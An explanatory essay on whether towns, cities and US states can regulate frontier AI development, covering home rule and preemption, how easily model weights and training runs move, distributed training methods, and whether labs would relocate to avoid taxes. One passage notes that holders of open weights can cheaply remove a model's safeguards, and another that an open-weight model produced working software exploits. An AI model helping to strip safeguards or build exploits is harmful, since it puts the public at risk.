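# Whether frontier AI development lies beyond the reach of local democratic jurisdiction

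## What would it mean for a local government to reach AI development?

Frontier AI development is the work of building the most capable general AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of mostly American companies do most of it. Several US state laws define a frontier model as one whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, and a frontier developer as a company or other person that trains such a model or starts to. National governments and US states have begun to write rules for these developers. Towns, cities and counties have also become involved, some because a company wants to put a data center (a building full of computers) on their land, others because their residents use AI products or worry about them.

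People disagree about whether a local government can affect the development of AI models themselves, and not only local buildings and the products residents use. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "reach", which can mean anything from taxing an office to halting a research program.

### The stages of development

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes building a general AI model as a process in several stages that requires large datasets, specialized staff and a great deal of compute. Compute is computing power, which in practice means specialized chips and the software and infrastructure that run them. Dividing the work into five stages helps with questions of jurisdiction.

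Research staff design the model and prepare the data. The company buys or rents chips and houses them in a data center. During the training run, the chips process the data and adjust the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. These strengths, called weights, are saved in computer files as a very long list of numbers and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the files and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the files, which makes the model open-weight, but most leading American labs keep theirs secret. In the last stage, deployment, data centers run copies of the weights to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference.

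Training and deployment are less distinct than they were. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra compute when the model is used. A data center that only runs models for customers therefore contributes to what those models can do.

Now take an invented lab, Alder. It is a Delaware corporation, as many American companies are, and it spreads its work like this:

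| Stage | Where Alder does it |
|---|---|
| Research staff | An office in San Francisco |
| Chips and data center | A rented site in a rural county in Ohio |
| Training run | Staff in San Francisco start and steer it; the chips in Ohio and a second site in Iowa do the calculations |
| Stored weights | Ohio, with a backup copy in Virginia |
| Deployment | Servers in Oregon and Ireland, answering customers in New York City and everywhere else |

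No local government has more than part of frontier AI development within its jurisdiction. San Francisco has the people who build the models but none of the chips, and New York has customers. The Ohio county has a large data center, but its zoning officer may not understand the equipment inside.

This scattering limits local jurisdiction less than opponents of state and local AI rules suggest. David Sacks, as President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in December 2025 of a model "developed in state A, trained in state B, inferenced in state C" as part of his case for federal control of interstate commerce, according to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025). *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece on the startup news site AlleyWatch, makes a similar argument against city rules, saying that New York can regulate barbershops because a barbershop has an address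 in New York. But each stage of AI development still happens somewhere, and goods don't escape the laws of all the places they pass through just because they cross many borders on their way to a shop.

### Where local power comes from

American local governments act mainly through the police power, the general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people in their territory. Zoning, permits, licenses and quarantines all rest on it. The states hold this power in their own right. In *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, Frazier and Langrée write that it is limited by the powers the Constitution gives to the federal government and by the rights of the people who live in the state. Their model of a proper use is the quarantine, which applies to people in or entering a particular place and directly reduces a known danger there. They argue that laws on the training of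 AI models fall short of that standard because such laws would always regulate commerce between states. This is a forecast about litigation and not a ruling, but it shows the grounds on which a challenger would attack such a law.

A city gets its police power from the state. The federal Constitution does not mention local governments, and in *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907) the Supreme Court held that a state may change or withdraw a city's powers "at its pleasure". *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, examines how much power states have given cities. The older approach is Dillon's rule, named after John F. Dillon, a nineteenth-century chief justice of Iowa who distrusted city governments. Under this rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those fairly implied by the grant, and those indispensable to the city's purposes. When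 it is unclear whether a city has a power, the court decides that it does not.

Home rule loosened this. A home rule provision, usually in the state constitution, lets a local government legislate on its own affairs without asking the state each time. It comes in two main forms, and the difference matters for a subject as new as AI:

- The older form, which Missouri adopted first in 1875, gives a city authority over "municipal affairs" and protects its laws on those affairs from the state. Judges decide what counts as municipal, and they have often read the term narrowly.
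- The form that most home rule states now use gives a city nearly the whole range of subjects open to the state legislature, but lets the legislature override any local law it dislikes.

Suppose a city wanted to require a permit for every large training run. Under Dillon's rule, it would need a state statute granting that power, and no legislature is likely to have written one. Under the newer form of home rule, it could pass the ordinance and wait to see whether the state objected. Under the older form, a judge would have to decide whether training a model for the world market is a municipal affair. California's constitution follows the older form, so San Francisco would face that question if it wanted its rule to survive a contrary state law, and it would not easily win. Richard Schragger, a legal scholar whom the chapter cites, observes that most local regulations have some effect beyond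 the city limits, and few activities have effects as widespread as those of AI training.

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It is express when a statute forbids local rules on a subject, and implied when a court finds that a local rule conflicts with state law or that the state has occupied the whole field. Punitive preemption, a more recent and harsher kind, also penalizes officials or governments that keep a forbidden rule on the books. Seventeen states have constitutional clauses that direct judges to interpret local powers broadly or otherwise protect local autonomy. These clauses have done much to limit implied preemption in Kansas and Alaska, but *Home Rule Reinforcement* finds them poorly suited to stopping express preemption. Illinois has a stronger protection, which requires a three-fifths majority in the legislature to preempt local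 rules in an area the state has not regulated before.

States use preemption freely. Kushner (2026), in *State preemption laws are changing the land use landscape*, reports that the National Association of Counties counted more than 500 bills in 40 states with clauses that would preempt county authority over land use. These are bills, not statutes, and the association ties the trend to housing, but similar proposals have begun to cover data centers. Sum and Woluchem, in *Pennsylvania's Power*, object to proposals in that state that would bypass municipalities in decisions on AI infrastructure.

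Congress can preempt both state and local law. Even where Congress has not acted, the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars state and local laws that unduly burden trade between states. The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial stake in AI companies, argues that some recent state AI proposals could be vulnerable under this doctrine, but concedes that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed it.

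Other countries arrange these powers differently. English councils act under powers Parliament gives them. A 2011 statute lets them do most things a private person may do, but it does not give them a general power to make regulations, and ministers can take a planning decision away from a council. In China, a unitary state, higher authorities can annul local rules and higher levels of the Communist Party choose local leaders, so a city may play a large part in building the AI industry but have little independence in deciding whether to do so.

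### Four kinds of jurisdiction

A government can have a hold on Alder's land, on Alder as a company, on something Alder does, or on harm that Alder causes.

A local government has jurisdiction over the land within its borders. The Ohio county can apply its zoning code, limit noise and refuse a building permit, to the extent that Ohio has left it those powers. These powers are strong while the building is still being planned, and they don't depend on who owns it. But they apply to the site, not to the computing done there. A zoning officer can count the diesel generators but has no obvious way to tell whether the servers are training an AI model or processing a bank's accounts.

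A company falls under a local government's jurisdiction if it has its legal seat, an office or regular business in the area. San Francisco can tax Alder's business there, and a city with the right powers can require a license or demand documents. A company may still give a city less than it asks for. Before the New York City Council's hearing on AI on October 5, 2026, Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would send representatives, while SpaceXAI had answered a subpoena but would probably send no one.

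Jurisdiction over conduct covers acts within the city limits, whoever performs them. New York already has such a law for AI, Local Law 144 of 2021, which regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first in the nation. Intro 2602, a bill before the council at the October hearing, goes much further. It would forbid anyone to market, sell or deploy an AI model in the city unless an outside validator had checked it, and would require every system to have a "kill switch". AlleyWatch points out that a company could not avoid the bill by moving its headquarters to Austin, because the bill applies to sale and use. The company could, however, stop selling in New York. The bill would also not cover a model that Alder trained in Ohio and kept for its own researchers, so long as nobody deployed it in the city.

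Jurisdiction over effects is the claim that a government may act on harm to its residents even when the cause lies elsewhere. Another of the New York bills, Intro 2600, would let people sue an AI company for foreseeable harm if a third party exploited the company's failure to maintain reasonable safeguards. Alder would have made the decisions about those safeguards in San Francisco and put them into the model in Ohio, yet it would pay for the harm in New York. Of the four, this reaches furthest back into development and is the most open to the objection that one city is making rules for everyone.

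a16z would draw the line elsewhere, between use and construction: states may govern how people use a technology within their borders, but how developers train a model is a national question. The distinction is clear on paper. In practice a rule about use can change construction, because a developer that wants to sell in a large market may train its one model to satisfy that market's rules.

### Three strengths of control

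A government with a hold on Alder can do three quite different things with it, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A local government can raise the cost of AI development, for example by taxing office space in San Francisco or electricity in Ohio, but a developer will continue as long as the model is worth more than it costs. The government can also let a developer build, train or sell only on certain conditions, such as publishing a safety plan or paying for a new substation. The force of a condition depends on what the developer would lose by refusing it. Finally, the government can stop the activity by refusing a permit or banning an act. A moratorium does this temporarily by halting new applications or permits.

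The three overlap. Intro 2602 reads as a condition, but the penalty is $25,000 per instance, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, has said that for a swarm of AI agents it would apply to each agent. At some volume of use, the fine would amount to a ban. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026) complains that parts of the package would require businesses to meet standards that nobody has yet written. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to comply, but the argument is sound. If a permit requires a validator's approval and no validator qualifies, the condition is a ban until one does.

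When the Ohio county turns Alder away, it stops only the construction of a building there. If Alder builds the same thing two counties over (displacement), the model is delayed slightly or not at all. To stop development, a government would have to prevent Alder from training the model anywhere.

### The two arguments

The case that frontier AI lies beyond local reach runs as follows:

1. Model weights are files, and whoever holds them can copy them to suitable machines anywhere.
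2. Labs can move their staff, their offices and their legal seat to places with friendlier rules.
3. National governments control much of the compute, or protect it from local interference.
4. Therefore no local government can bind the development of frontier AI.

Each premise undercuts a different kind of local jurisdiction. If the weights can be moved elsewhere, control of the site does not give a local government control of the finished model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after their release. If the lab can leave, authority over the company lasts only as long as the company tolerates it. National protection of compute weakens local control of land. However, a lab's ability to move shows little unless moving would cost it less than complying, which the argument does not state. The conclusion is also very broad. It might be easier to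 defend the narrower claim that no locality can *stop* development, leaving open whether one can make it more expensive or attach conditions.

The reply has premises of its own:

1. The leading labs cluster in a few cities, where the researchers and investors they need already are.
2. Training and deployment need physical data centers, which need land, electricity and permits.
3. Host places can tax and license what happens within their borders.
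4. Host regions can legislate for the companies based there or doing business there, as California has done in SB 53, its law on frontier developers.
5. Therefore the places that host AI development can bind it.

People who argue this way usually start from others' failure to act. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Menin once taught a university course called "When Cities Take the Lead", on what cities should do when the federal government deregulates or does nothing, and that she regards AI as one of the clearest cases. Hillary Ronen, a former San Francisco supervisor, makes a similar appeal to local officials in *Local Leadership in the Era of Artificial Intelligence And the Tech Oligarchy*. Her list of local tools includes land use, public utilities, taxes, the city's own purchasing and rules for private users of AI. Nearly all of the list concerns data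 centers and the use of finished products, and it has no separate heading for training.

The fourth premise of the reply also shifts slightly from city to state government. California is a host region with its own legislature and police power, but San Francisco has only the powers the state allows it. A San Franciscan may well regard a state law as a product of her own democracy, but her board of supervisors did not pass it and cannot amend it.

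Most of the premises on the two lists are compatible. Labs can cluster in San Francisco and still be able to leave, and a data center can need a county's permit even if the national government could override the county. The dispute is then largely about how much a lab would give up to stay near its researchers and its power supply, and how much effort a national government would make to overrule a county that had refused a permit.

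## Can model weights and training runs be moved out of reach?

A finished model's weights are easy to copy, but training its successor is much harder to move because it takes a great many chips and fast links between them. The first premise of the argument against local jurisdiction is only about the weights, so even if it is true, the rest of development may still be within reach of local rules.

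### Copying the file

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights. One trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second moves that file in a little over 13 minutes. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts typical consumer upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second. At that speed, the same transfer would take about a day and a half.

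Closed labs rarely publish the sizes of their models. For OpenAI's GPT-4, *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) cites outside estimates from about 0.4 to 1.8 trillion parameters and treats them as rough orders of magnitude. The sizes of open-weight models are easier to determine. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3*, the description the company published with the model. Most of these parameters take up only four bits (half a byte) each, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) recorded a download of 1.56 terabytes. That download would take about 21 minutes over the 10-gigabit link.

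Suppose the Ohio county ordered Alder to keep its weights inside the county. Alder could send a copy to Virginia within hours, and an inspector would find nothing missing because the original would still be there.

### What the file needs

The file is useless without chips to run it. Kimi K3 sends each fragment of text through only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialized parts of the network. This reduces calculation but saves little memory, because different fragments use different experts and all of them have to stay loaded, as the chip maker AMD (2026) explains. AMD fitted one working copy onto eight of its large data-center chips, where the weights filled about two thirds of the memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, reports that the model barely fits on a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and that running it on Nvidia's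 B200 chips takes at least 16. Moonshot recommends 64 chips or more for efficient service, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

Eight chips fit in one server, which a business can rent by the hour and which is too small to attract a zoning board's attention. A developer training a frontier model from scratch needs far more hardware. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest data centers, such as Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The developer would also need training data, code and experienced staff, none of which comes with the weights.

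Whoever holds a model's weights, however, can continue training from where the developer stopped. Moonshot did this with its own model, K3. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in the fall of 2026, is a further-trained version of K3. Others who downloaded K3 could attempt the same without paying for the original run. The weights are therefore valuable as a starting point for further training as well as a finished product, which weakens any rule meant to control the main training run.

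### Three situations for a local rule

A local rule could restrict storage, for example through a county ban on keeping the weights of dangerous models within its borders. It could place a duty on the developer, such as publishing a safety plan. Or it could restrict the training site, for example by allowing a data center on condition that nobody uses it for a training run above a certain size. If the local government has the legal power to make these rules and can check whether people obey them, how well they work depends on who has the weights.

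| Who has the weights | Rule on storing the file | Duty on the developer | Rule on the training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lab, which keeps them secret | Fails: the lab complies by storing the file elsewhere | Works while the lab is within the government's jurisdiction | Works on future runs at that site |
| The lab, which serves customers from several sites | Fails: another site takes over the traffic | Works, and can cover sales to local customers | Leaves the finished model alone; works on future runs there |
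| Anyone who has downloaded them | Fails: nobody can find every copy | Works on the developer's next release, but not on copies already out | Leaves the copies alone; others can train them further elsewhere |

Keeping model weights secret helps the regulator. As long as Alder's security holds, only Alder can decide where its weights go, and a government that can fine Alder has some influence over that decision. California's SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. If Alder's weights were stolen, the government's position would be closer to what it is after an open-weight release, and the new holder would also be hiding.

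Serving a model from several data centers greatly weakens a rule that covers only one of them, but it has little effect on a duty that applies to Alder as a company. If a county in Oregon closed Alder's servers, Alder could send the requests to Ireland, provided it had spare capacity there. Customers in New York might notice a short delay, but a New York rule on sales to New Yorkers would still apply.

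Once a model's weights are public, the developer no longer decides who runs them. On the day K3 was released, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. If a county had shut down one of these providers, the other six could still have offered the model.

How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model came out.

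Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its capability index between January and May 2026. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The second range may be closer to the truth, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also points out that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

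On these figures, a local rule that binds only the closed labs has between three and ten months before a model of similar ability is available to download. That is a short time for a city council, but still useful. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that overseeing the frontier shows a government what a much wider range of people will soon be able to do. This advance notice has limited use if nobody spends the time preparing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped.

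### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training is harder to move than a file because the chips have to keep comparing notes. In the simplest arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and repeat the same cycle:

1. Each group takes a different batch of data and calculates how every weight should change to fit it better.
2. The groups send one another these proposed changes and average them.
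3. Each group applies the average, so that all the copies remain identical, and takes the next batch.

A frontier model is too big for any one chip. Groups of chips split up single calculations and exchange the partial results, as *Towards Scale-Up Networking* describes. The chips update each other multiple times per second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Pluralis, a company that builds systems for training over the internet, concedes in *Decentralized Training Looms* that internet links are roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center.

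Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. If the participants used ordinary home connections and exchanged 32 bits for every parameter, one round of updates would take about eight days. The training needed some 235,000 rounds, so it would have taken about 5,000 years.

### Synchronizing less often

The obvious remedy is to talk less. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy alone for up to 500 steps before the sites compare results. Call the weights they all started from θ₀ and the weights at the n sites after those steps θ₁, θ₂ and so on. The sites then calculate the average change:

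Δ = [(θ₀ − θ₁) + (θ₀ − θ₂) + … + (θ₀ − θₙ)] / n

DiLoCo treats Δ as a suggested direction and adds momentum from earlier rounds, so changes that keep pointing the same way grow larger. This gets better results than subtracting Δ from θ₀, which would just average the copies. Every site starts the next round from the result. With 500 steps between rounds, the sites send about one five-hundredth as much data as they would if they synced after every step, with a small loss in quality.

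That penalty grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from later experiments that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute. Nobody has tried training across 10,000 sites, but extending the trend suggests that such a run would need about six times as much compute as a centralized one to reach the same performance.

DiLoCo still sends all its data in one burst and makes fast sites wait for slow ones. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends the model in pieces at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes the waiting by letting each site train at its own speed. A central program combines the pieces as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent them. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and picks up the shared weights when it returns. *The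 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four US regions, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, performed as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data center.

Google's purpose was to cope with broken hardware. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the share of time spent on useful work rose from 40 percent with the chips in one synchronized group to 86 percent with 16 independent groups. But losing a site's permit would affect a run in much the same way as losing its power. If one of 16 equal sites had to close mid-run, the other 15 could carry on with about a sixteenth less total computing power. Under the ordinary method, a sudden closure would stop the run until engineers reorganized it.

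### A few large campuses or thousands of small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on what these methods mean for governance, separates two developments that people often discuss as one, although their implications for a town are almost opposite. Very large cloud companies may spread a training run over several of their own data centers, while volunteers and small firms may pool their computers over the internet.

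Microsoft, Google and other large companies are building gigawatt-scale data centers with links between them, according to Epoch AI. One reason is that several gigawatts of electricity are easier to find across several counties or states than in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Each of the dozen sites would still need land, a grid connection and permission. The developer would therefore depend on more local governments than it would with a single site, but each government could do less alone, because refusing an equal share of the project would remove only about 8 percent of its power.

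Spreading a training run over thousands of small sites, such as computers in homes and offices, would leave local governments with no data center to inspect and no substation to refuse. So far these runs have been small. The largest that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of the biggest frontier models.

Two newer runs show the state of the art. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. The run was substantially larger than earlier ones of this kind. The paper reports that the model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, including Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023, though the comparisons are not fully controlled. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors, mostly with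 consumer graphics chips, trained for 40 days on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text).

By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six computing operations per parameter per token. That puts Pluralis-8B's training at about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/4,000 of the 10^26 threshold in state laws. A model the size of Covenant-72B would have to train on some 230 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold, whereas DeepSeek V3 trained on 14.8 trillion.

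Projects that train models over the internet are growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that their scale has increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts the trends will continue, because somebody would have to supply the chips for that growth. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the states' threshold. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, some $30 billion, could easily pass the threshold. But companies rich enough to build at that scale have little reason to use home computers, because a data center is more efficient. Epoch AI forecasts that internet training won't catch up with the frontier this decade.

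Further training is easier to spread across many locations than the main training run. In one common method, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Most of the chips only generate attempts, and they can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need fast links. INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 computers in this way to improve QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Since developers increasingly get their gains from this stage, a rule on large training sites may come to cover less of what makes a model capable, even if no one ever trains a frontier model from scratch on scattered computers.

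### Duties that follow the developer

Placing the duty on the developer avoids many of these difficulties. Ball, who favors private certifiers authorized by government over a central regulator, argues that rules should apply to the firm rather than the model, because developers adjust their models almost weekly, today's frontier model is soon ordinary, and software can be copied without limit, whereas only a few firms work at the frontier. If San Francisco had the legal power to make Alder test its models and report the results, the duty would be the same whether the weights were in Ohio, Virginia or both, and whether Alder trained on one campus or twelve. Alder could escape the duty only by moving the company, or at least the business that brings it under the city's authority, which takes longer than moving the weights.

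Such a duty is only as effective as the government's power to enforce it against the firm. Moonshot is based in Beijing (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), so an American city would have little hope of inspecting its laboratory or collecting a fine. The city might have more success regulating the American companies that run Kimi for paying customers. Moonshot's own license takes that approach. Willison reports that a business selling access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months. The clause is aimed at firms large enough to find and sue. A city could regulate the same firms when they sell to its residents, but it would be regulating the model's use, not its development.

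Redistributors are even harder for a government to reach. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosts a copy of an earlier Moonshot AI model, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), under an account that isn't Moonshot's. Such copying is a normal part of open-weight publishing. But if a government persuaded Moonshot to withdraw a model, copies like that one would remain, and whoever held them might be anonymous, abroad or both. They could also change the model. Ball points out that people with the weights can often remove its safeguards using very little compute, after which the developer's duty to build them in no longer protects anyone.

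Training over the internet also raises the question of who the developer is. In the Pluralis-8B run, contributors came and went, and each computer received only some of the model's layers, so a government enforcing a rule against storing the model would have had trouble finding anyone who broke it. However, the run relied on a small set of machines that its operators controlled, and a government could place duties on those operators if they were within its jurisdiction. If a project had no such operators, the government would have to pursue the contributors one at a time.

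## Would an AI lab leave a place that taxes or regulates it?

A duty on a developer works only while the developer stays within the jurisdiction's reach. Companies can change their legal seat fairly easily and founders can move, but there is little sign so far that frontier labs have moved their research staff out of the San Francisco Bay Area to escape a tax or a rule. The evidence suggests that a city imposing a modest burden would lose some researchers over the years, but probably not the whole lab.

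A lab has a financial reason to leave when:

burden it would escape > cost of moving + value of what it would lose by leaving

A rule on sales to local customers, like the one proposed in New York, gives Alder no reason to move, because it would apply wherever Alder was based. Alder could avoid a local payroll tax by moving, but the move might not save it money. Suppose San Francisco taxed Alder's payroll at an extra 1 percent, and Alder had 1,000 researchers there who cost it $1 million a year each. The tax would come to $10 million a year. If the researchers got 1 percent less done somewhere else, Alder would lose about as much as it saved, even if the move itself were free. This assumes their work is worth only what Alder pays for it. If it is worth more, as Alder presumably hopes, the loss would be greater than the saving.

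A lab that lost three months to a move could also lose most of its lead over a free competitor, because the best downloadable model is only about three months behind.

### Two views of city power

In *City Limits* (1981), the political scientist Paul Peterson made the classic case that cities have to please mobile firms. He argued that scholars had wrongly treated cities as small nations. Unlike a nation, a city cannot issue passports, keep outsiders from entering or put tariffs on imports. People and money come and go, so a city that taxes heavily to help its poorer residents risks driving away taxpayers and attracting more people who need help.

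Peterson therefore expected cities to favor "developmental" policies, which strengthen the local economy, and to avoid "redistributive" ones. He expected ordinary political bargaining to be limited to "allocational" policies, such as everyday services, which have little effect on the local economy.

A local rule on AI safety does not fit neatly into this scheme. If San Francisco made Alder test its models for dangerous abilities, a local employer would bear the cost, while nearly all the benefit would go to people elsewhere, since only about one in 10,000 of the world's people lives in San Francisco. For the city's economy, this resembles redistribution to outsiders. Peterson's theory implies that San Francisco would leave such rules to the national government.

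In *City Power*, the legal scholar Richard Schragger challenges both the claim that cities can do little in the face of global capital and the claim that they should do little. He accepts that firms can leave, but his *Is a Progressive City Possible?* (2013) calls the story of capital flight "overstated", partly because much of a city's economy serves local customers and couldn't serve them from another state. That reason doesn't apply to a frontier lab, which sells to the whole world. His other reason fits AI much better: firms that depend on shared ideas and a large supply of skilled workers settle near similar firms, and would lose some of that benefit by moving away.

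Schragger points to New York and San Francisco, which have prospered with relatively high taxes and heavy regulation, and to the hundreds of cities that have adopted living wage laws. The two cities are weaker evidence than they seem, since their success may be what allows them to tax heavily, and nobody knows how much richer they would have been with lower taxes. Schragger doubts that cities in serious decline could do the same.

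Cmar's interview *What is City Power?* describes the economic limit on cities as a "false constraint" and the power of states to override them as a real one. On this view, San Francisco should worry more about California overriding its taxes and regulations than about AI labs moving to Austin.

### Why labs gather in the same places

Economists call the benefits of locating near similar firms agglomeration economies. Three of them matter for AI.

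A shared labor market is one advantage an AI lab would lose by leaving. A researcher in San Francisco can change labs without moving, and the lab she leaves can look for a replacement nearby. State law is partly responsible for this advantage, because California doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements, which elsewhere can stop an employee from joining a rival.

Knowledge also passes between firms, usually when people change jobs. Papers leave out much of what a team learns about why a training run failed, but a new hire may already know it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, a few miles from their old office. Biotechnology firms have gathered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for similar reasons.

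Being near investors may also keep AI companies in place. *Forget the glass towers* (Neely, 2026) describes AI startups and venture capital firms paying up to $140 per square foot in Jackson Square, a nineteenth-century San Francisco neighborhood with an office vacancy rate of 18.5 percent. They paid to be on those few streets even though more than 40 percent of office space was empty in the nearby South of Market district. Nearby venture capital probably matters less to the largest labs, which can raise money from the public. Anthropic, for example, filed to sell its shares in October 2026.

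In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, the economist Enrico Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 American inventors over time. The ten largest clusters in each field held 69 percent of the country's inventors in computer science, 77 percent in semiconductors and 59 percent in biology. Inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field then produced considerably more patents, and better ones.

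Following the same person before and after a move is a better test than comparing San Francisco's inventors with Cleveland's, because it rules out the explanation that big clusters simply have more talented people. But an inventor may move because a better job is waiting for her, and patents are an imperfect measure of frontier AI research, much of which labs keep secret. Still, the result supports Schragger's claim that a firm gives up something valuable when it leaves.

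If Alder moved to Austin alone, it would lose the advantages of being near other labs. The labs could keep those advantages if they all moved there in the same year, but rivals have no easy way to arrange that. This makes the city they are already in less likely to lose them, though that could change if one or two large labs left and others began to follow.

### Where the labs are now

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. Google and Meta are headquartered less than an hour's drive south, in Mountain View and Menlo Park. Google DeepMind runs its research from London as well as California, and Mistral is in Paris. In China, Moonshot AI is in Beijing, while DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are in Hangzhou.

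The labs' American offices have grown quickly. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased another 115,000 square feet in downtown San Francisco in November 2026 for its hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive. AI companies accounted for more than half of the office space leased in the city that year, and the overall vacancy rate fell below 30 percent for the first time since the pandemic. Tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in the first half of the year, a pace that *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (The Real Deal, 2026) compares to a peak in 1996.

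National figures show the same concentration. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reports data from VTS, which sells software to landlords and tracks the space that tenants are looking for. Across 17 US markets, AI companies made up 34 percent of the technology tenants looking for offices and 46 percent of the square footage those tenants wanted. One San Francisco district had a quarter of the country's AI office demand. VTS has a commercial interest in a busy office market, but its platform handles more than 60 percent of the country's best office space.

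The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records that the company has thousands of jobs in the state and will keep hiring and adding offices there.

The labs are also growing outside California. In July 2026 Anthropic leased an entire 16-story, 466,000-square-foot building in Manhattan, according to The Real Deal's *Anthropic finalizes Hudson Square 466K sf building lease* (2026). Its existing New York office had 15,000 square feet. At 150 to 200 square feet per person, a common allowance, the new building would hold between 2,300 and 3,100 people. This expansion is hardly an escape from taxes and regulation, since New York taxes high earners heavily, its state law on frontier developers takes effect in January 2027, and the city council has been considering the bills described earlier.

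### How much taxes move researchers

The best evidence on taxes comes from Moretti and Wilson (2017), in *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*. They studied "star scientists", the most prolific 5 percent of American patent holders, from the late 1970s to 2010. Inventors give their home state on each patent application, so Moretti and Wilson could count how many moved between each pair of states each year and compare changes in those flows with changes in taxes. Their basic equation is:

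log(P_od / P_oo) = η[log(1 − τ_d) − log(1 − τ_o)] + η′[log(1 − τ′_d) − log(1 − τ′_o)] + fixed factors + error

P_od is the share of scientists in state o who move to state d in a given year, and P_oo is the share who stay. The personal tax rate is τ and the corporate tax rate is τ′, so a scientist keeps a share 1 − τ of her income. The fixed factors are the features of the two states that don't change, such as California's weather and its existing technology firms. η and η′ measure how strongly moves respond to taxes.

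The long-run elasticity estimates were about 1.8 for personal income tax and 1.9 for corporate income tax. Between 1997 and 2006, about 25 star scientists a year moved from California to Texas. With an elasticity of 1.8, a California tax increase that cut scientists' after-tax income there by 1 percent relative to Texas would eventually have raised that number to about 25.5.

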